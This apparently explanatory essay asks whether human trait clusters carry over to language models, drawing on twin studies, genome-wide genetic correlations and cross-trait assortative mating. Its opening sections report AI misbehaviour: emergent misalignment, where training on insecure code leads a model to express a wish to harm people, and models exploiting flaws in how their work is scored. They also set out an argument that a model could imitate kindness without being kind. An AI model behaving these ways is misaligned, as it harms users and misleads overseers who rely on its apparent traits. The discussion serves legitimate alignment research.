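# Genetic and developmental causes of human trait covariation, and whether they carry over to language models

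## What is being compared: trait clusters in people and in language models

Trait covariation is the tendency of two or more traits to rise and fall together. Psychologists have studied it in people for about a century, and they usually find that people who score high on one socially valued trait, such as honesty or self-control, score somewhat above average on several others. An honest person, for example, is more likely than average to be kind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also behave in ways that look like traits. Some flatter their users more than others do, and some admit ignorance more readily. The question is whether a developer who trains a model to be honest should expect it to become kinder too.

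Developers would like good traits to cluster in language models, because some traits are much easier to train than others, and training the easy ones would then also instill the hard ones. For example, *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that it may be hard to train a model never to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, since that would take training tasks without such flaws. But the same clustering would also let training in one bad trait instill others, as seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

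### Traits, correlations and general factors

A trait is a lasting tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way, which people have to different degrees. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires, filled in by the person or by someone who knows them well. *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?* notes that in the Big Five, the most widely used scheme for classifying traits, straightforwardness and altruism are both parts of agreeableness, while self-discipline is part of conscientiousness. The rival HEXACO scheme has a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which separates sincere and fair people from sly and greedy ones. A link between honesty and kindness can therefore be within one trait or between two, depending on the scheme.

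Researchers measure traits in language models by testing behaviour rather than by questionnaire. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked a model at least a hundred test questions per trait and had a second model grade how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that tells how closely two measures go together across a group. To compute it, one first puts both measures on a common scale: subtract the group's average from each person's score and divide by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely the scores spread. Call the results zx and zy. The correlation is then

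r = the average, over everyone in the group, of zx × zy

People who are above average on both measures, or below average on both, raise the correlation r, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. If r is 0.3, the best straight-line prediction for someone one standard deviation above average on the first measure is 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second.

*The influence of self-concept on prosocial behavior in delinquent juveniles* gives a small, complete example from 387 young offenders. Self-concept is how people see and value themselves, belief in a just world is the belief that people get what they deserve, and prosocial behaviour means acts such as helping and sharing.

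| | Self-concept | Belief in a just world | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.18 | | |
| Self-control | 0.25 | 0.42 | |
| Prosocial behaviour | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

All six correlations are positive, and none is large. The correlation between self-control and prosocial behaviour, for example, is 0.32. If both scores follow a bell curve, a juvenile in the upper half for self-control has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the upper half for prosocial behaviour, compared with 50 per cent if the two were uncorrelated.

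When every measure in a table correlates positively with every other, a single score can replace them all, with some loss of information. A general factor is a statistical dimension of this kind, which summarises what many correlated measures share. In the table above, the best weighted sum of the four scores captures about 48 per cent of the total variation, against 25 per cent if the four were uncorrelated. This does not show why the scores correlate, because a single common cause and a chain of causes can both make every correlation positive. The researchers who collected these data tested a chain rather than a single underlying quality of good character. In their model, self-concept influences belief in a just world, which influences self-control, which influences prosocial behaviour.

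Honest people are slightly more likely to be kind, but the difference is too small to notice in a single acquaintance. *Co-occurrence Patterns of Character Strengths and Measured Core Virtues in German-Speaking Adults* compared 24 character strengths with ratings of six broad virtues, one of which, humanity, covers kindness and love. With age, sex and differences of method held constant, honesty correlated 0.19 with humanity, 0.27 with justice and 0.16 with temperance. On the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.19 means that a person in the more honest half of the population has about a 56 per cent chance of being in the half rated higher on humanity.

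Some valued traits are barely correlated in people. *Relating Rational and Experiential Thinking Styles With Trait Emotional Intelligence* found the six HEXACO traits mostly unrelated to one another. The only positive exceptions were honesty-humility's moderate correlation with agreeableness and its small correlation with conscientiousness. If language models reproduce human trait clusters, they should also reproduce the lack of correlation between other traits.

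### Two meanings of "traits go together"

Everything so far concerns correlation across individuals, where researchers measure many people once and see whether those high on one trait tend to be high on another. The developer in the opening example is instead asking about joint change, meaning whether changing one trait in one system also changes another trait in that same system.

Two traits can be correlated across individuals because they share a cause, such as upbringing. Altering one trait directly leaves that cause unchanged, so the other trait need not change. Altering a trait also affects only what depends on it, and a correlation doesn't show which trait depends on the other.

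If the chain is right, a programme that raised the young offenders' self-control should also raise their prosocial behaviour, which comes later in the chain. It should not change their self-concept, even though self-concept and self-control correlate at 0.25.

Hunter and colleagues call joint change in a model "spillover" and define it by a subtraction. Measure trait B, push trait A up, and measure B again:

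spillover from A to B = (score on B after raising A) − (score on B before)

with scores on a standardised scale. Spillover from A to B need not equal spillover from B to A. In people, honesty-humility and narcissism correlate at roughly −0.40, and that figure is the same whichever trait one starts from. In their models, training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism moved honesty-humility by only −0.08. No single correlation coefficient can describe a pair like that.

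Most of the human evidence concerns how traits correlate across individuals, because nobody can retrain a single trait in a person as cleanly as a developer can in a model. Most of the model evidence concerns how traits change together. An argument from one kind of evidence to the other has to account for this difference as well as the differences between people and machines.

### Where a model's traits could come from

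A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of books, articles, web forums and computer code. At each point, a procedure called gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the prediction, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable.

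No step in this procedure aims at honesty or kindness, but much text is about people, and it is hard to predict what people will do without some idea of what they are like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story that a pretrained version of Claude, the model made by their employer Anthropic, helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David has secretly wanted the job for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to track what Linda knows, what David wants, and what sort of man David is. If David has already lied twice, another selfish act is more likely.

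Marks and colleagues use "persona" for a character that a language model learns to simulate. Each character has a bundle of traits and may be a real person, a fictional one or an earlier AI system. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines personas more statistically, as "collections of correlated propensities", meaning traits that tend to appear together in the pretraining text and so end up together in the model.

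A model fresh from pretraining will continue any kind of document, so it is awkward to use as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. They format conversations as a script with two parts, a user and an assistant, and adjust the model's parameters so that it writes the assistant's lines the way they want. They can train the model to imitate example answers, or let it write its own answers, score them, and make the high-scoring kind more probable. Fine-tuning can use very little data compared with pretraining. Hunter and colleagues used 50 example answers to raise a given trait by imitation.

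### The inference from people to models, and the objection

With these terms in place, the argument that models should show human-like clusters goes as follows.

1. In people, certain traits correlate. Honest people, for example, are somewhat kinder than average.
2. Text written by and about people carries these correlations, so that an honest act on the page is evidence of a kind character.
3. A model that learns to predict this text learns the correlations too, and represents them as personas.
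4. Fine-tuning a model towards one trait shifts it towards personas that have the trait, and those personas bring their other traits with them.
5. Therefore, training a model on one trait should move its other traits in roughly the pattern that human correlations would suggest.

The fourth premise is the step from traits being correlated across individuals to traits changing together. Marks and colleagues rely on it to explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. They write that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". On their account, training on insecure code is evidence about what kind of character the assistant is, and the character's other traits follow. Hunter and colleagues draw a testable prediction from this. If models have inherited the structure of human traits, the correlations between traits in humans should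 predict the spillovers between traits in models.

The first two premises also differ more than they seem to. A model learns from descriptions of people, and those descriptions are biased. Fictional villains tend to be both dishonest and cruel, and obituaries seldom dwell on a kind man's dishonesty. Traits in text could easily be more strongly correlated than the 0.19 found among German-speaking adults, while some other traits could be more weakly correlated in text than in people.

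The main objection is that human traits cluster as they do because of how humans came about, and nothing comparable happens to a language model. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) gives an early version, arguing that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors left more children, presumably by being easier to trust and to form alliances with. But a creature could also win trust by keeping a strict record of honesty without caring about anyone, or by having a mind that others can read. Evolution produced the human mixture of niceness, kindness and compassion in a particular ancestral environment and with a particular kind of brain. Soares thinks that if those details were different, the result would probably be something people would not recognise as nice.

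Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the point in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One part, *Human Values Are Contingent*, suggests that people wince when a stranger drops a rock on a toe because the brain predicts other people with the same machinery it uses for itself. A model has no human body or brain to use as a template. The same part also suggests that friendship, romantic love and love of family then blurred into a general goodwill, when human ancestors were not yet clever enough to handle each relationship by explicit calculation.

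Another part, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, compares natural selection with gradient descent. Natural selection can only shape a creature through its genome, which holds about 750 megabytes in humans. This limit favours simple solutions, and real friendliness may be simpler to encode than knowing exactly when to fake it. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store very many separate conversational patterns. On this view, a model can learn to predict what honest and friendly people would say without becoming honest or friendly, just as a sober person can predict what drunk people would say.

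Someone who raises this objection can accept that human traits correlate and that text records the correlation, but still doubt the third and fourth premises. If a model holds its honest-sounding and kind-sounding patterns separately, with nothing like empathy or a shared upbringing to link them, there is no obvious reason why changing one should change the other.

The two camps agree on some points despite their different conclusions. Marks and colleagues concede that training a language model is quite unlike biological evolution or human learning. Soares and Yudkowsky grant, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, that developers might tune a model to act well in one respect and get good behaviour in many others, at least while models remain relatively weak. They worry more about what a far more capable system would really value, which a model's passing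 every test of kindness would not settle.

Judging the objection requires knowing what causes human traits to vary together and what each cause depends on. Some candidate causes are genetic, and explaining them involves heritability (how much of the difference between people goes with genetic differences) and genetic correlation (how far the genetic influences on two traits overlap). Others involve the choice of partners, natural selection or childhood events. Each human and animal case below lists what its mechanism requires. For instance, cross-trait assortative mating, in which people high on one trait tend to have partners high on another, can link the genes behind the two traits only if parents choose each other and children inherit from both. These lists make it possible to check whether anything in pretraining or fine-tuning plays the same role and, where nothing does, whether a model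 could still have acquired the same trait cluster from its training text.

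## Twins and genomes: how much genetic influence traits share

Honest people are somewhat kinder than average, possibly partly because some of the same genes influence both traits. Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one genetic variant affects two or more traits. They can estimate how much genetic influence two traits share without knowing which genes matter, either by comparing identical with fraternal twins or, since about 2015, from DNA. Little of this research deals directly with honesty or kindness. The largest studies are about mental disorders and the Big Five personality traits, so their evidence about good character comes mostly from agreeableness and conscientiousness.

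### How twins reveal shared genetic influence

Identical twins have the same DNA. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people, like other siblings. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other in some trait more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. This assumes that families, schools and friends do not treat identical twins more alike in ways that matter for the trait.

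Suppose that honesty scores correlate 0.55 between identical twins and 0.30 between fraternal twins (the figures are invented). The gap of 0.25 reflects only half of the genetic influence, because fraternal twins already share the other half. Doubling the gap gives the heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically due to genetic differences:

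heritability = 2 × (0.55 − 0.30) = 0.50

The rest of the identical twins' resemblance, 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, is the share due to shared environment, meaning whatever besides genes makes children in one family alike. The remaining 0.45 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait among people is associated with genetic differences between them. Human hands develop under genetic control, but the heritability of having five fingers is low because most people with fewer have lost them in accidents. A trait can also be highly heritable when the environment plays a role in causing it. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people with a genetic tendency to seek thrills who go to riskier places and get hurt there. A twin study would count their injuries as partly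 genetic.

Twin studies usually estimate the heritability of personality traits at 30 to 60 per cent, as Schwaba and colleagues report. Growing up in the same household makes people hardly any more alike in personality. The twin estimates may be somewhat high. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that estimated heritability at about 40 per cent, and twin studies tend to give higher estimates than studies of other relatives or adopted children.

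To extend the method to two traits, researchers correlate one twin's score on the first trait with the other twin's score on the second. Suppose that honesty and kindness correlate 0.40 within the same person. Suppose also that one twin's honesty correlates with the other twin's kindness at 0.30 in identical pairs and 0.17 in fraternal pairs. The same arithmetic then divides up the correlation of 0.40:

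| Source of the correlation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 2 × (0.30 − 0.17) | 0.26 |
| Shared environment | 0.30 − 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.40 − 0.30 | 0.10 |

Genes account for 0.26 of the 0.40, or 65 per cent of the correlation. How far the genetic influences on the two traits overlap is a separate matter, because it also depends on how heritable each trait is. If both heritabilities are 0.50, then

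genetic correlation = 0.26 / √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.52

The genetic correlation is the correlation between people's genetic propensities for honesty and kindness. Its square is about 0.27, so about 27 per cent of the genetic variation in kindness overlaps with that in honesty. A genetic correlation can be high even when genes explain little of the variation in either trait. If both traits had a heritability of only 0.10, a perfect genetic correlation would add only 0.10 to the correlation between the traits themselves.

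A genetic correlation between two traits does not show whether changing one would change the other. It would not if both traits merely depend on the same biological pathway, but it would if genetic variants affect the second trait by changing the first. For example, variants that influence how the body handles nicotine affect the risk of lung cancer through smoking, so carriers who quit smoking lower their risk.

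### Personality and mental health in twins

Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, examined genetic overlap and joint change in 1,538 pairs of Norwegian twins, 577 of them identical. The twins were 12 to 18 years old at the start and filled in questionnaires up to three times over about four and a half years. From the answers, the researchers computed one general factor that summarised the Big Five and another, which psychologists call the p factor, that summarised symptoms of seven kinds of mental disorder, from depression to delinquency. Each factor accounted for a little under half of the variation in its measures.

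Teenagers who scored high on the personality factor tended to be outgoing, curious, calm and organised, but were only slightly more agreeable than others. Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to kindness, so the factor is a poor measure of good character. The factor loadings, which measure how strongly each trait goes with the factor, were 0.71 for extraversion, 0.65 for openness, −0.55 for neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety, low mood and emotional swings), 0.53 for conscientiousness and 0.25 for agreeableness.

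At any one wave, the two general factors correlated between −0.44 and −0.51, so teenagers with higher personality scores tended to have fewer symptoms. To look for joint change, Waaktaar and colleagues separated each twin's long-run level from the ups and downs around it. They then tested whether a higher personality score than usual for that twin predicted fewer symptoms than usual at the next wave, and whether symptoms predicted later personality scores in the same way. These cross-lagged effects were all negligible, and the only statistically significant one explained about 1 per cent of the fluctuation in symptoms.

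The two factors have a sizeable correlation across individuals, but there is almost no sign that changing one changes the other. However, the waves were about two years apart, so a faster effect could have appeared and faded between them, and nobody deliberately changed the twins' personalities. The researchers write that only an intervention could settle whether one factor affects the other.

Genes explained 70 per cent of the long-run differences in personality and 83 per cent of those in psychopathology, and the genetic correlation between the two was −0.55. When the researchers combined the three waves into one score for each factor, about a quarter of the genetic variation in each score (26 and 27 per cent) was shared with the other. Their figures imply that genes account for roughly two thirds of the correlation between the combined scores. As in the invented example, genes can be the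 main reason two traits correlate even though most of the genetic influence on each trait is specific to that trait.

A larger British study, *The p factor* (Allegrini, Cheesman and colleagues, 2019), looked more closely at the p factor in childhood. It used ratings of 7,026 twin pairs at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16 by parents, teachers and the children themselves. The measures included hyperactivity, depression, conduct problems, psychopathic tendencies and a lack of prosocial behaviour, so this p factor has more to do with character than the Norwegian one. It was 50 to 60 per cent heritable at every age and for every kind of rater. The genetic influences were also fairly stable, with genetic correlations of 0.49 to 0.78 between parents' ratings at different ages.

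The makeup of the factor depended on who rated the children. Autism traits and antisocial behaviour had the highest loadings when parents or teachers did the rating, while emotional problems, depression and anxiety had the highest loadings when children rated themselves. Parents' and children's versions of the p factor correlated only about 0.3 to 0.4, and teachers' and children's only 0.1 to 0.2. Every measure also had substantial genetic influences of its own. The children seem to have had a general liability to problems, but a good part of each p score reflects who gave the ratings.

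### Genetic correlations from DNA

Researchers can now estimate genetic correlations in unrelated people. They begin with a genome-wide association study, which covers millions of places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA. At each place, they test whether people with one letter score slightly higher on a trait than people with the other. Because so many tests would produce a lot of flukes, they count a difference as a finding only if chance alone would produce so strong an association less than once in 20 million tests. The result is a long list of very small effects.

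Comparing the lists for two traits then shows how much genetic influence they share. If the variants that slightly raise the risk of depression also tend to raise the risk of anxiety, the genetic correlation is positive. The most common method, LD score regression, relies on people tending to inherit neighbouring variants together. A variant's measured effect therefore includes the effects of the neighbours inherited with it. If two traits share genetic influences, the product of a variant's measured effects on the two traits should be larger, on average, for variants with more such neighbours. Using some of the same people in both studies would not create this pattern. The steepness of the pattern gives the shared genetic variation, and dividing that by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities gives the genetic correlation, as in the twin method.

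The two lists can come from entirely different people, which is not possible in twin studies. For example, it would be hard to find enough people with both borderline personality disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder to study how the two occur together. Schwaba and colleagues report that geneticists obtained a genetic correlation of 0.77 from separate studies of each disorder.

DNA studies find much lower heritabilities than twin studies, typically about 10 per cent for personality traits. They miss rare variants and the effects of variants acting in combination, and very large studies rely on short questionnaires, which add measurement error. A genetic correlation estimated from DNA therefore describes common variants with small, separate effects, and other genetic effects could show a different pattern.

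### Fourteen psychiatric disorders

The most detailed map of shared genetic influence so far is of mental illness. In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (*Nature*, published online December 2025), Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues combined genome-wide studies covering 1,056,201 cases. The genetic correlations between the disorders fell into five clusters, which the researchers modelled as factors. They also fitted a model with a p factor above the five, and the last column of the table gives each factor's loading on it.

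| Factor | Disorders that mainly define it | Loading on p |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive | Anorexia nervosa, obsessive–compulsive disorder | 0.50 |
| Schizophrenia and bipolar | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder | 0.59 |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder | 0.61 |
| Internalising | Depression, anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.95 |
| Substance use | Dependence on or problem use of opioids, cannabis, alcohol and nicotine | 0.63 |

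On average, the five factors explained about 66 per cent of the genetic variation in the disorders, but they explained only 13 per cent for Tourette's syndrome, the fourteenth disorder. Grotzinger and colleagues found 238 places in the genome (loci) associated with at least one factor. They also divided the genome into 1,093 regions and looked for genetic correlations between pairs of disorders within each. They found 458 clear correlations, of which only three were negative, so a variant that raises the risk of one disorder rarely protects against another.

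The p factor had weaker support. The model that included it fitted the data nearly as well as the model with five correlated factors, and 160 loci were associated with p in the way the model predicted. But if a variant works through p alone, its effects on the five factors should be proportional to their loadings on p, and at 117 loci they clearly were not. One of these loci was in the region of chromosome 11 where the most pairs of disorders overlapped. Eight disorders were involved there, but the neurodevelopmental factor showed no effect. Grotzinger and colleagues conclude that p alone cannot explain the shared risk.

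The p factor mostly captures a proneness to distress. The internalising factor loads on p at 0.95, so the two are almost the same, and p had a genetic correlation of 0.64 with neuroticism. *Dissecting the polygenic architecture of psychopathology via singular value decomposition* reports nearly the same correlation with neuroticism, 0.62, for the main dimension across eight genome-wide studies of psychiatric disorders.

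Most of these analyses used people of European-like ancestry, and the results may carry over to other ancestries better for schizophrenia than for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. People with one disorder may tend to have partners with another, which can inflate genetic correlations, but Grotzinger and colleagues think this alone is unlikely to explain the high overlap within clusters.

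### The Big Five

Genome-wide studies of ordinary personality have been slower to produce results, especially for the traits closest to good character. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 237,390 to 682,688 people per trait. The study found 208 loci for neuroticism and 14 for extraversion, but only 7 for openness, 3 for agreeableness and 2 for conscientiousness. Neuroticism had by far the largest sample, which partly explains the gap.

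Even these few loci include a possible case of pleiotropy between valued traits. Gupta and colleagues found that variants near the gene FOXP2 were associated with both agreeableness and conscientiousness in their largest sample, about 224,000 American veterans. Schwaba and colleagues link the same gene to every Big Five trait except openness. The gene is involved in how connections between brain cells change with experience, and they suggest that it may affect how people learn from rewards.

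Schwaba and colleagues also describe their own study of up to 1.14 million people, which brought the number of known loci for the Big Five to well over a thousand. Neuroticism correlated genetically with all ten psychiatric disorders they examined. Openness correlated genetically with nearly all of them, even though open people are not usually found to have more mental illness than others. The observed correlation between two traits is therefore an unreliable guide to their genetic correlation, and vice versa.

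The genetic influences on agreeableness were also less consistent across groups than those on the other four traits. When the researchers compared countries, age groups, questionnaires and kinds of rater, the genetic correlations between groups averaged 0.72 for agreeableness and 0.90 for the other traits. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, they suppose that some variants make people more sarcastic, and that Americans find sarcasm more disagreeable than the British do. Those variants would then lower agreeableness scores more in the United States. If something like this is happening, the effect of genetic variants on agreeableness scores depends partly on what a culture considers agreeable.

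Such associations could come from family background instead of genes. Comparing siblings is a good check, because each child receives one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. For the Big Five, comparisons within families give nearly the same results as ordinary genome-wide studies. Family background and the way people choose partners seem to distort the results more for depressive symptoms and for rule-breaking and impulsive behaviour.

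Gupta and colleagues also tested whether personality and mental illness affect each other, using genetic variants as stand-ins for the traits, a method called Mendelian randomisation. Neuroticism appeared to raise the risk of depression and anxiety, and both disorders appeared to raise neuroticism. Agreeableness and the two disorders appeared to lower each other. These results seem to conflict with the Norwegian twin study, in which personality and symptoms did not affect each other. However, the studies measured different things, and neuroticism alone can do harm while a general factor stays the same. Mendelian randomisation also works best when variants have large effects through known mechanisms, and Schwaba and colleagues caution that personality variants have small effects through poorly understood ones.

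### Is a general factor a cause or a summary?

Psychologists disagree about whether p causes mental disorders or only summarizes them. If p is a cause, such as a proneness to strong negative emotion, then a treatment that lowers it should reduce the risk of many disorders. If p is only a summary, curing one disorder would lower p but would not necessarily help with the others. Pettersson (2025), in *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor*, defends p against several criticisms.

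Fried and colleagues concluded that researchers might as well use a simple count of diagnoses instead of p, because p scores correlated 0.99 with the count in one wave of a large survey and 0.87 in another. Pettersson replies that a reliable measure should show a high correlation of this kind, and that their method exaggerated it. In his own analysis of nine diagnoses in Swedish records, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.57 once he removed a restriction that Fried and colleagues had used.

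Other critics doubt that p is the same factor in every study. When Watts and colleagues left out one questionnaire scale at a time, the factor sometimes changed drastically. Pettersson did the same in ten other datasets, and the factor barely changed. Even when he reversed the weights, so that the disorders that had counted most now counted least, people's scores still correlated 0.87 on average with their original ones.

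These replies show that p is a dependable measure, and it predicts later troubles such as criminal convictions and overdoses. They are weaker evidence that p is a cause, because any average of many positively correlated measures barely changes when the weights change, whatever made the measures correlate.

Pettersson concedes that data can yield a general factor even when no general cause exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this for intelligence tests in 1916, and his idea applies well to genes. For example, ten traits might each depend on a random 50 of 100 independent genetic influences, all equally strong and all pushing in the socially valued direction. Any two traits would then share about 25 influences and correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. These positive correlations would produce a strong general factor, even though no single influence affects all ten traits.

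Genetic variants can tell these possibilities apart. A variant that works through a general cause should affect every trait in proportion to that trait's loading, whereas one of Thomson's influences affects only some traits. An earlier study of 11 disorders, led by Grotzinger and published in 2022, found only two variants that passed this test for a p factor placed above several narrower ones. Pettersson objects that the test tends to miss variants that affect both p and a narrower factor. In his simulations of such variants, it wrongly ruled out a link with p about 98 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, some of the 117 loci that did not fit the general pattern in the 14-disorder study could have a general effect as well as a specific one.

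Studies of single questionnaire items point to both general and specific genetic influences. Schwaba and colleagues report that many variants affect the 12 items of a neuroticism questionnaire in proportion to the items' loadings on the general factor, while others affect worry, nervousness and tension but not loneliness or guilt. Genetic overlap may also depend on severity. According to *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor*, one study found that people's total psychiatric problems had a high genetic correlation with common conditions but a low one with rare conditions such as schizophrenia. For now, the best reading seems to be that liability is partly general, with a lot of more specific influence as well.

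A general factor can be real without being a factor of goodness. Pettersson reanalysed an older study in which five to eight judges watched each of 940 people over one to three days, in interviews, group discussions and coffee breaks, and rated them on 100 descriptions. The main dimension in the averaged ratings ran from socially poised and charming people to fearful and anxious ones. People at the poised end also tended to be rated as warmer and more compassionate (a loading of 0.46 towards that end). But the dimension was almost unrelated to being "ethically consistent" (a loading of 0.03) or "guileful, manipulative" (0.09).

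### What the genetic explanation requires

Genes shared between traits can make those traits correlate only if people inherit different genetic variants and some of those variants affect more than one trait. Variants that raise one valued trait must also tend to raise others, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone carried the same variants, genes would still help make people honest and kind, but they could not explain why more honest people also tend to be kinder.

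## Spouses who match on different traits: how mating inflates genetic correlations

Cross-trait assortative mating can make two traits genetically correlated even if no variant affects both. If honest people tended to marry kind people, for example, their children would inherit variants that favour honesty from one parent and variants that favour kindness from the other, so the two sets of variants would occur together more often than by chance.

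Cross-trait matching has a different effect from ordinary assortative mating, in which partners match on a single trait, as when tall people marry each other. Bilghese, Manansala and colleagues (2023), in *A General Approach to Adjusting Genetic Studies for Assortative Mating*, worked out what each pattern does in one generation. Cross-trait matching can create a genetic correlation where none existed, while matching on one trait can only strengthen an existing one.

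### Partner correlations predict genetic correlations

Geneticists knew about this problem but had mostly ignored it when interpreting genetic correlations as evidence of pleiotropy. Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, tested how much it matters. They measured how strongly partners' traits correlate, both for the same trait and across different traits, in 40,697 probable couples from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and in 373,283 Danish couples. The British data covered 20 traits, such as education, smoking and body mass index, and the Danish data covered six psychiatric disorders.

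They then compared the partner correlations with genetic correlations for the same pairs of traits. Partner correlations accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance in the genetic correlations. Some pairs, like body mass index and hip circumference, measure nearly the same thing, so both correlations should be high. But when the researchers kept only pairs with genetic correlations below 0.30, the figure was still 68 per cent.

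Genetic correlations could also be a cause of partners' correlations across traits, rather than a result. If people match on body weight, for example, and weight shares genes with a second trait, then partners will correlate across the two traits. However, a model in which partners match on one trait at a time fitted the partner correlations poorly.

### Correlated effects and correlated scores

"Genetic correlation" can mean two things, and cross-trait mating makes them differ. The effect correlation, calculated across variants, is positive if variants that raise one trait also tend to raise the other. A person's genetic score for a trait is the sum of the effects of the variants they carry. The score correlation, calculated across people, is positive if people with high scores for one trait tend to have high scores for the other.

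When people choose partners at random, the effect correlation and the score correlation are equal, so researchers seldom distinguish them. But only the effect correlation requires pleiotropy to be positive, as a small calculation shows.

In a simple example, two traits, A and B, have no genes in common and are uncorrelated in the parents' generation. Each has a heritability of 0.5. The correlation between partners is 0.5 for A with A, B with B and A with B. The parents' genetic scores are scaled to have a variance of 1.

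A person's genetic score for a trait correlates √0.5 with the trait itself. The mother's score for A therefore correlates with the father's score for B at

√0.5 × 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.25

A child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random part, which depends on which copy of each gene the parents happen to pass on. The random parts for A and B are independent, because different genes are involved. The covariance between the child's two scores is therefore a quarter of the sum of four parental covariances. Within each parent the two scores are uncorrelated, so only the two covariances between the parents count:

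covariance = ¼ × (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125

The variance of the child's score for A also rises a little, because the parents' scores for A correlate at 0.25. The random part adds 0.5:

variance = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.25) + 0.5 = 1.125

The same holds for B, so the correlation between the two scores is 0.125 / 1.125 = 0.11. Border and colleagues also got an average of 0.11 when they simulated this case with realistic genomes. In the children's generation, people with a genetic tendency towards A have a somewhat stronger genetic tendency towards B, so the correlation is not a statistical error.

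The usual methods then overestimate the correlation. The table gives the simulated results for two traits with no shared genes.

| | After one generation | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| True effect correlation | 0 | 0 |
| True score correlation | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Estimate by residual maximum likelihood | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Estimate by LD score regression | 0.21 | 0.44 |

LD score regression is the more biased of the two methods. The worked example shows where the bias comes from. People who carry a variant for B have also tended to inherit variants for A, so a genome-wide study of A finds that the B variant has a small effect on A, equal to 0.125 times its effect on B. Variants that really affect A appear 1.125 times as strong as they are. The same happens in a study of B, and the two lists of measured effects then correlate at

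(2 × 1.125 × 0.125) / (1.125² + 0.125²) = 0.22

which is close to the simulated 0.21. The false effects count twice, once for each trait.

These figures describe an extreme case, because if two traits are uncorrelated within people, all the partner correlations can be 0.5 only if partners match perfectly on the sum of the two traits. With partner correlations of about 0.13, which is realistic for mental disorders, the same calculation gives a score correlation of only about 0.03 after one generation.

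### How much of the psychiatric overlap mating could produce

Border and colleagues next ran the simulation with real partner correlations and heritabilities. They gave each psychiatric disorder a separate set of variants, paired simulated people the way Danish couples pair up, and calculated the genetic correlation that LD score regression would report between two disorders. They divided this by the published genetic correlation for the same two disorders. A ratio of 1 would mean that mating alone could produce the whole published correlation.

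After five generations the ratio averaged 0.29. It was 0.83 for alcohol use disorder with schizophrenia, with a wide margin of error (0.59 to 1.24), but only 0.21 for anxiety disorders with depression. Mating also fell far short of explaining the correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Misdiagnosis can add to the inflation. With 5 per cent of diagnoses wrong, three generations of mating produced nearly all of the published correlation between attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and depression.

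The simulations support the 14-disorder study's doubt that partner choice could explain the overlap within clusters such as anxiety and depression. But alcohol problems and schizophrenia belong to different clusters. If partner choice affects other correlations between clusters as much as it affects the one between these two disorders, it contributes more to the p factor, which is based on those correlations, than to the narrower factors.

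The projections assume that partner correlations stayed the same for five generations and that people match directly on the measured traits. They also leave out any effect of parents' traits on children through upbringing. Border and colleagues warn that other mating histories could fit the same data.

The assumption of constant matching has some support. *Assortative mating across nine psychiatric disorders is consistent and persistent over cultures* (Fan, Rasekhi Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly five million Taiwanese couples with Danish and Swedish ones. The correlation was positive for all 81 combinations of a disorder in one spouse with a disorder in the other. Among Taiwanese born between the 1930s and the 1990s, the correlation changed clearly over the decades for 16 combinations, and it became stronger in 15 of those. These births cover two or three generations, so assuming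 constant matching over the five simulated generations is still partly guesswork.

### Which couples match, and on what

Partners may also resemble each other because they have lived together. One spouse's depression can bring on the other's, and this kind of similarity is not evidence about the genes they brought to the relationship. To reduce this problem, Torvik, Sunde and colleagues (2024), in *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health*, used only medical records from ten to five years before the birth of a couple's first child, when most of the couples had probably not yet met. The study covered all 93,963 couples in Norway who had their first child between 2016 and 2020 and met its residence requirements.

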